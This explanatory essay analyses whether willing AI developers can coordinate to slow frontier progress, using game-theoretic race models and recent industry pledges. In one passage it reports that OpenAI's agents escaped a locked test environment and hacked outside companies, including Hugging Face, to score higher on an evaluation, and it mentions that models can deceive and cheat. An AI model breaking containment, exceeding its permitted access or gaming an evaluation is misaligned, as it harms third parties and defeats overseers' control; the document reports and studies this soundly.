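# Can AI developers who are willing to coordinate on safety make up for those who are not?

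## What is coordination among willing developers, and why is it hard?

Coordination among willing developers means that some of the companies building advanced AI accept a shared safety commitment while others do not. Those that accept form a coalition, and a developer that could join but declines is a holdout. Such coordination mainly concerns frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. Several of them have said they would slow down, or pay for costly safety measures, if their rivals did too, but no agreement covers all of them.

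The most prominent attempt to start such a coalition began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that the industry had to slow the rate at which its models improve. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs the former xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon. That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through. Meta did not join them.

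Amodei gave two reasons for the timing. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model repository Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the whole internet.

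### What the proposal asked for, and whom it bound

Amodei's plan has three steps, though he did not insist on their order. First, every frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to its models and processes. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that this would start with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

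Only the commitment on evaluators was binding, and it applied only to Anthropic and rested on the company's word. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a common commitment between two of the largest laboratories. None of the four executives accepted a limit on speed. Rival companies that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Global coordination was left for governments to attempt.

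A broader commitment followed on 29 September, when six companies signed an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and says the accord covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. None of these measures limits how fast the companies develop AI. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* also points out that the accord created no legally binding rules.

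In September, the middle step of Amodei's plan was for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law was an obstacle. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace, and most of that essay is about legislation. The shift suggests that Amodei did not expect agreement among companies to be enough.

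### Pausing and pacing

Pausing means stopping the development of more capable models for a time, while pacing means slowing it so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's plan is a form of pacing in which companies keep training models but take the time to align them (roughly, to make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. In the November essay, Amodei called pausing infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not develop such models first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

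Anthropic has not always taken the same position. In June, according to Axios, it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. Its positions don't flatly contradict each other, because a company can want a pause mechanism to exist without wanting to use it, but they give rivals some reason to be unsure what Anthropic would sign.

The choice between pausing and slowing down matters to a coalition because developers give up more by pausing, but a pause is easier to define, since training runs either stop or continue. "Slower" has no natural threshold, and Berkowitz wondered the morning after the endorsements whether the companies would agree on what it meant. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had already warned that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between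 keeping it and breaking it, which leaves the other parties with nothing definite to respond to.

### From one company to all of them

A developer can act alone without anyone else's consent, as Anthropic did on evaluators. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, and in September it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). But a company acting alone will stop once it can no longer bear falling behind.

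A developer can instead make a conditional commitment, a promise to act that binds only if named others act as well. This protects the company from being the only one to slow down. But if two companies each promise to slow down if the other does, both can keep their word and still continue at full speed because neither goes first. Altman's pledge on evaluators avoided this problem only because Anthropic had already acted.

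The members of a coalition are bound to one another whether or not outsiders follow. The White House accord is a coalition in this sense, though its commitments are modest. A coalition on pacing would require much more of its members, because they would slow down while holdouts did not.

The last possibility is an agreement among all developers, including those in China and those who think the danger is exaggerated. The best-known early call for one was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called for all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who had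 signed the letter, founded xAI the same year.

Amodei now says that the idea made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right, but even with better models, the letter would have given no laboratory any reason to believe that the others would stop. A chief executive who fully agreed with it would still have had to decide whether to stop alone.

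### Two games that look alike

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain from cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, describe how one could arise in AI. A company cuts its safety work to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. If they all do, their relative positions end up roughly the same as if none had, but their systems are more dangerous. The argument holds only if being first is at least moderately valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since late entrants in many industries do better than pioneers.

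One form of the problem is free riding, in which a party benefits from others' cooperation without bearing any of the burden. A holdout that races while a coalition slows down gets a somewhat safer world, can use any safety research the members publish, and gains some of the customers they lose.

How hard the problem is depends on the payoffs. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between slowing and racing. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

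The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing.

In an assurance game, which economists also call a stag hunt, each party prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the others to do so:

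| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that racing past a rival that has slowed is now worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the developer thinks racing might end in a catastrophe that would hurt it too. A's best choice now depends on what B does. If both slow or both race, neither wants to switch on its own.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. In the assurance game, slowing gives A an expected payoff of 3*p* and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing still gives 3*p*, but racing gives 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so racing is better however confident A is that B will slow.

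In an assurance game, members of a coalition mainly need good evidence that they are all slowing down, which inspectors can supply. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence would not stop a developer from racing, because it gains by racing even when it is certain its rivals have slowed. The coalition then has to change the payoffs, with fines or lost customers for developers that race, or payments to those that comply.

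Axios calls the developers' position the classic prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but a laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well. The two games differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it knew that its rivals had slowed, and public statements are poor evidence of this. Altman, for example, has said that pacing is in everyone's interest. A developer in an assurance game would say so sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would have just as much reason to say it, since in both tables A does better when B slows, whatever A intends to do.

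According to Berkowitz, on the night of the endorsements David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they did not, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Slowing down would be some evidence of a developer's sincerity, but a developer that did not slow down might still sincerely want a joint slowdown and put the chance of its rivals joining below one half.

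The distinction also bears on whether embedded evaluators can do the job Amodei gives them, which he compares to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. In effect, Karpf is claiming that the developers are in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, where monitoring is useless without punishment. The history of industry self-regulation gives this claim some support. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and they suggest this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. Two industries are a small sample, but anyone who expects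 evaluators to be enough on their own has to assume that the developers already have the preferences of the assurance game.

Cooperation is easier when the same parties meet repeatedly, because the threat of retaliation makes betrayal less attractive and the prospect of reciprocity makes cooperation more attractive. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore come to resemble an assurance game. Developers meet again with every new model, but according to the same paper, very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up its own development, slowing down is more urgent but also harder to sustain through mutual threats and favours.

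Coordination also gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose the assurance game above has five developers, and slowing is worthwhile only if all the others slow. A developer that is 80% confident that each of its four rivals will slow, and treats their decisions as independent, is only 41% confident that all four will. That is below one half, so the developer races. Much of the appeal of a coalition of the willing is that each member has to trust fewer companies, though this helps only if restraint by a few is worth having.

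### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues draw five factors out of the general version of this calculation. Let *a* be a developer's payoff when both slow, *b* its payoff when it slows alone, *c* its payoff when it races past a rival that has slowed, and *d* its payoff when both race. Slowing is rational when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

If *a* is greater than *c*, as in the assurance game, this rearranges to

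*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

The right-hand side is the confidence that a developer needs before it will slow. With the payoffs in the assurance table it is one half. The five factors either raise *p* itself or lower the confidence needed:

| Factor | What it means | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Others are likely to cooperate | *p* rises | 1/2, as before |
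| Shared upside | Slowing together is worth more | *a* from 3 to 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | Slowing alone costs less | *b* from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Racing past others gains less | *c* from 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worse | *d* from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

Trust among the American developers started low. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, recalls that Musk co-founded OpenAI and now calls its chief executive "Scam Altman", and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. The pledges on evaluators gave the companies a chance to build trust. Anthropic has begun working with its evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement did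 not meet Altman's September promise of employee-level access. The researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said it fell far short. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme fulfils the White House accord, as OpenAI claims, but a rival deciding how far to rely on OpenAI's word will probably still remember Altman's promise. Askell and colleagues observe that trust of this kind runs in cycles, because a company that sees another lose confidence in it has reason to lose confidence in return.

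The shared upside has grown since 2023, if Amodei is right about what extra research time would achieve. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is one executive's judgement about research that nobody has done yet. A developer that expected little from the extra time would estimate a much lower value for *a*.

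Most developers complain about exposure. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow on its own. Amodei says the American companies as a group can slow by no more than their lead over China without Chinese projects pulling ahead. Their exposure is then low within that limit and severe beyond it, so the plan depends heavily on how long the lead is. If it is six months, the companies cannot get the "extra year or two" unless China slows too.

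Selling shares to the public also adds to a developer's exposure, because a listed company that slowed alone would have to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Karpf notes that Amodei, despite the concern in the essay, did not delay Anthropic's own share offering. Anthropic may therefore be increasing its exposure while OpenAI limits its own.

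Low advantage is the hardest of the five to find in the present industry. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to have the most to gain from a rival's restraint, since a small burst of progress is enough to overtake. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse, because a developer that gets ahead can use its better model to build the next one sooner. Competition for recruits creates some pressure the other way. Amodei tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. If so, a developer that races past its rivals loses recruits. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and it concerns practices that require little sacrifice compared with giving up months of progress. The speed limits on recursive self-improvement in Amodei's proposed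 legislation would reduce the advantage far more directly, because they would deny every developer the fastest way to get ahead.

The shared downside became easier to imagine over the summer. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. The downside could also be political. Berkowitz reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and such a law would restrict careful and careless developers alike.

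A company, though, considers only the loss it expects to suffer itself. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that courts, customers, regulators or the company's own conscience turn it into a loss for the company. Companies also differ in how likely they think a disaster is. A developer that thinks the danger is remote sets *d* high and sees little wrong with everyone racing. Its more cautious rivals know this, expect it to race, and lower their own *p*, so one company that is confident the danger is remote can keep several worried ones from slowing down.

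## When will competing developers hold one another back?

The payoffs in the tables above were arbitrary, and changing one of them turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Which of these games AI developers are in depends largely on how dangerous the race is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a simple model. Suppose two players can each build a superintelligent AI or hold off, and both get 0 if neither builds. A player that builds alone gains *W* if the AI turns out as intended and loses *D* if it ends in disaster, which has probability *q*. If one player holds off, the other does better by building only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means that *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The players are in a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below that value and an assurance game when it is above. If *D* is nine times *W*,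 the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster.

So danger makes restraint easier if developers believe the danger is real. But this calculation leaves out most of what developers decide, such as how careful to be, how fast to go and what to do when a rival speeds up. Two formal models include some of these decisions. Their results conflict on whether rivals should know more about one another, which matters a great deal to a coalition that plans to rely on inspectors.

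### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

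A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety altogether, so when μ is 10 the most capable team will usually win anyway, but when μ is 0.5 a less skilled team can easily make up the difference by being reckless.

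Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s* on average and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is better by *se*, and the trim brings in ε*se*/μ. Its cost is ε/*n*, which is the added chance of disaster multiplied by the chance that this team is the one that wins. The gain and the cost balance when

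*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at total safety if that fraction is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety. Two teams with full enmity and μ = 2 take every precaution. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%. A small cut in safety adds as much to a team's chance of winning with five teams as with two, but each team wins only one time in five, so it seldom faces the risk created by its own cut. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster with five teams to 20%, because losing is less bad for each team. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would help to merge teams, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

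*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) later found a starker effect from the number of competitors. It modelled firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the model, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but when there are more, they race even though they expect to lose by reaching it.

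### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by their result about information. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In equilibrium it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1, so strong teams can be careful while weak teams take more risk.

Now suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and let Δ be the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must choose a level at least Δ lower to overtake, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise *s* to Δ/*e* before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is half a point ahead chooses *s* = 0.5, while one that is a tenth of a point ahead chooses *s* = 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance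 of disaster.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand. A team in that position has to consider that it might win anyway, in which case cutting safety would only add risk. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a definite reason to cut safety.

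Adding teams or sharing information does not always make the race more dangerous. Extra teams can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. Open information can be safer than private information when skill and enmity both matter little. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if every team knows every team's capability.

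Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more important exception. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. They studied two states instead of *n* teams and added luck, so a higher score only improves the odds of winning. The more it improves them, the more decisive the race. The race is still at least as safe when states know nothing about capabilities as when each knows only its own. But open information is more dangerous than private information only in a decisive race, where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When luck matters more, open information is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind stops trying to catch up, and a state that is nearly level with its rival has less to gain by cutting corners.

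Emery-Xu and colleagues take their historical examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about production. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness about capabilities might have prevented this race. In contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 spurred competition by revealing a capability. It showed the Americans that a close rival was ahead, and they hurried their own delayed programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit the theory, so the cases show how the mechanism could work but don't test it.

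AI may well be a decisive race. If models that build their successors make a lead of a few months permanent, small differences in capability matter a great deal, and published rankings of who is ahead could do harm.

But all of this assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, at the same time as its rivals. A team therefore can't see a rival cutting corners and respond, or slow down and wait to see who follows, although a coalition would want its members to do both.

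### A race in which rivals can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the proposal in Amodei's essay. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

In the model, two firms each have a level of capability, and each can change how fast its own level grows at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The higher of the two levels is the frontier. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. It advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, so two firms that race will eventually exceed it. Pacing means advancing at exactly *g*.

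A disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, one can happen at any time, and the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) stays the same or rises as the frontier advances. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability *x* whose rival has capability *y* earns profit at the rate exp(α*x* − β*y*). Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount later profits at a rate *r*, which must be larger than α − β or their total discounted profit would be infinite.

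A hazard that changes with distance is awkward to compare with anything, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a single number. Let *R* be the value of racing forever from the safety threshold, per unit of current profit. The effective hazard λ is the constant hazard that would produce the same value:

λ = 1/*R* − *r* + (α − β).

If the hazard really is constant above the threshold, λ is just that constant.

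Whether the firms hold each other back depends on how λ compares with the cost of slowing down. A firm that paces gives up 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time. If it does so alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α. If both firms pace, each is also spared the harm that the other's extra progress would have done, and the cost falls to (1 − *g*)(α − β). These two costs are the cutoffs:

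| Effective hazard λ | Lasting outcomes when both firms start at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

Below the lower cutoff, each firm can guarantee itself more by racing, whatever its rival does, than it would get if both paced, so no threat can keep it to a slower pace. Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows, so the firms would not all keep racing forever. Between the cutoffs, the situation is much like an assurance game, in which both firms would rather pace together but racing is still the best response to a rival that always races.

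Unlike players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, two firms that can see each other's progress immediately can sustain pacing whenever it earns both of them more than racing. Between the cutoffs, they can do so with what game theorists call a grim trigger, in which both pace until one stops and then both race forever. If racing is the only lasting outcome, that is because the firms themselves profit from it. Everyone else may lose badly, but the firms do not count those losses.

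The cutoffs also suggest how high the risk of disaster must be for self-interest to sustain pacing. Suppose that racing together would multiply each firm's profit by about 2.7 a year, which makes α − β equal to 1, and that safety research keeps up with half of full speed. Pacing then cannot last unless the hazard is at least 0.5 a year, or roughly a 39% chance of disaster within twelve months. If racing raised profits at only a tenth of that rate, the cutoff would fall to 0.05. Rapid commercial growth therefore makes it much harder for self-interest alone to sustain restraint, and AI companies are growing rapidly.

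Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs, because firms that pace then give up less. Greater patience also helps when the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worse dangers later in the race.

### Why either outcome can last

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the region between the cutoffs with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The lower cutoff is then ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and the upper is ½ × 2 = 1.0. Per unit of current profit, two tied firms at the safety threshold get 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4 by pacing forever and 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/2.9 = 0.3448 by racing forever, so pacing is better for both.

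But suppose one firm is at the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. The leader slows to a speed of 1/2 while the follower races at 1, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time, the leader's progress raises its profit at a rate of 2 × ½ = 1 and the follower's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, so the leader's profit stays constant. After discounting, the leader's profit over this interval is (1 − exp(−0.6))/3 = 0.1504.

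Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. If the rival will keep racing, the former leader will have to race too. The rest of the future is then worth exp(−0.6) × 0.3448 = 0.1892, which brings the total value of slowing down to 0.3396. This is less than the 0.3448 from racing all along, so the leader will not slow down. If the rival will instead slow down once it catches up, the rest of the future is worth exp(−0.6) × 0.4 = 0.2195 and the total is 0.3699, so the leader will slow down.

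The leader makes the same sacrifice for the same length of time in both cases. The only difference is what it expects its rival to do later, and each expectation leads to behaviour that confirms it. So either outcome can last, and two industries with the same technology and profits could behave quite differently.

In this example, a leader that slows loses only about 0.005 if its rival doesn't reciprocate and gains about 0.025 if the rival does. By the same reasoning as in the earlier formula for *p*, the leader should slow if it thinks the chance of reciprocation is above roughly 17%.

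That figure depends on the lead being small. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, then by the same arithmetic a leader more than 0.29 ahead will keep racing even if it is certain its rival would reciprocate, because it would have to spend too long giving away its advantage. Armstrong and colleagues found that close races are the most dangerous, because a leader with a comfortable margin can give up some of it to be safer. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm cannot both be safe and stay ahead, so a comfortable margin is a reason not to slow down.

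Firms may also fail to hold back because they start too late. Two tied firms that are already past the threshold must pause to become safe, and they remain exposed to the hazard while safety catches up. With the same constant hazard, pausing is better than racing only if the frontier is no more than about 0.06 past the threshold, a wait of about 0.12 units of time. A race at that hazard would last 1.1 units on average before disaster. Firms that start further past the threshold keep racing, even though they know the danger, because safety would take too long to reach to be worth the wait. If safety research today is well behind the most capable models, developers could satisfy the condition on λ and still not slow down.

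### When rivals cannot see new progress

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately, but real developers use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only on deployment, which is also when the capability starts to generate profit and risk.

Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, and one secretly starts racing. For a period of length *L* after the cheater's extra progress first appears on the market, its rival is still releasing models developed at the slower pace. The rival's response then reaches the market, and both firms race from that point on. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps until disaster strikes.

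The value of cheating, *B*(*L*), is easy to work out with the example's parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9. While the rival's deployed models still advance at 1/2, the cheater's profit grows at a rate of 2 − ½ = 1.5. Discounting at 3 and the hazard of 0.9 outweigh this, so the expected value of its profit shrinks at a rate of 2.4. Once both are racing, profit grows at only 1 and the expected value shrinks at 2.9. Adding the two periods gives

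*B*(*L*) = (1 − exp(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + exp(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

With no lag, *B*(*L*) equals 0.3448, the value of an open race. As the lag gets longer, it rises towards 1/2.4, or 0.4167, which is more than the 0.4 a firm gets from pacing. Setting *B*(*L*) equal to 0.4 gives exp(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, so *L* = 0.61. The threat of a race is enough to keep both firms pacing only if the lag is shorter than this. Otherwise, each firm does better by cheating and knows that the other does too.

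Repeating the calculation for other constant hazards shows how quickly the tolerable lag changes:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | No limit |

The time unit is arbitrary, so 0.61 does not mean seven months and is better compared with the length of the race. At a hazard of 0.9, firms can tolerate a lag of a little over half the average time to disaster, while at 0.6 they can tolerate only about a twentieth of it. Firms that see the danger as moderate would therefore need to watch each other very closely, while firms that see it as extreme would hardly need to. But whatever the lag, two firms that each expect the other to race will both do so.

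Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before deployment, which would strengthen the case for using such evaluators. This partly answers Karpf's objection that monitoring is useless without penalties, because between the cutoffs the firms themselves impose the penalty by racing. Below the lower cutoff, Karpf is right, and even perfect monitoring would achieve nothing.

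In the model, an internal system is harmless until its developer deploys it. This assumption is hard to accept, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of a test environment. If internal systems are dangerous, secret racing exposes everyone to risk before anyone can respond. It would also expose the cheater sooner, which might make cheating less attractive.

### Waiting for someone else to stop

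Faster news is not always better, even among rivals that can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had already studied a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never restart and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, because a firm that stops loses ground for a long time before its rival follows. In the paper's numerical example, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

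They then allow each firm to suspect that its rival will never stop. In their earlier example, suppose each firm sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms may still stop together, since waiting to check would take too long. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep racing until it learns that the other has stopped. Neither stops first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow.

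The 8% is so low because a race in this example quickly leads to certain disaster, and the firms hardly discount the future. If the danger were milder, they would need more trust. The more interesting result is that a monitoring system that reports fairly quickly can be worse than a slow one, because it tempts every firm to wait for the others.

### Two kinds of knowledge

Information adds to the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* but usually supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's work, because the firms learn different things and can do different things in response. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how able they and their rivals are. They can't change their ability, and the race is over before anyone could respond to a rival's recklessness, so they can use the information only to judge whether a gamble is worth taking.

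In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rival has been doing. If one firm speeds up, its rival stops holding back once it finds out, so better information shortens the time a firm can benefit from cheating. This discourages cheating only because firms can respond to what they learn. If they had committed themselves to fixed plans, seeing one another's speed would have no such effect.

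A coalition would therefore do best to reveal whether its members are keeping to the agreed pace and to be more careful about revealing who is ahead. The two are hard to separate, because anyone who knows how fast a developer has been moving can roughly estimate how advanced it is. But an evaluator inside a company could at least confirm that the company had kept to a limit without publishing how its best model performs.

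Sharing the research itself could slow laboratories down, according to a model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. If they all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a competitive reason to hurry. Each one's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger its own work added. They would therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this, since they come late, leave things out and help foreign rivals as well.

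### What the models leave out

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms, and the frontier has more. Gan's baseline has three laboratories. If one of them adopts the jointly optimal pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry achieves much less than it would under a rule for everyone. The two-firm case is probably the most favourable, because each firm has only one rival to watch and supplies all of the punishment itself.

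*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also treats the speed of safety research, *g*, as fixed, whether the firms race, pace or pause. Amodei's argument about 2023 was that research on weak models teaches little about strong ones. If so, *g* depends partly on how capable the frontier models are, and firms that slowed down would slow safety research as well. But firms that paced could also raise *g* by moving staff and computing power into safety work. The model allows for neither effect.

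With *r* = 3 and a time unit of one year, future profits are discounted so heavily that a dollar due in a year is worth five cents today. If the unit is ten years, the discount rate is a more ordinary 30% a year, but then racing together raises profits by only about 10% a year, which is slow for a young industry. The two cutoffs do not depend on *r* when the hazard is constant, so the three regions would remain if the discount rate changed. However, a different rate would change how long firms are willing to wait for safety to catch up.

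Some of the simplifications make restraint look harder than it is. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, an executive who also cared about dying, or about other people dying, would behave as if λ were higher.

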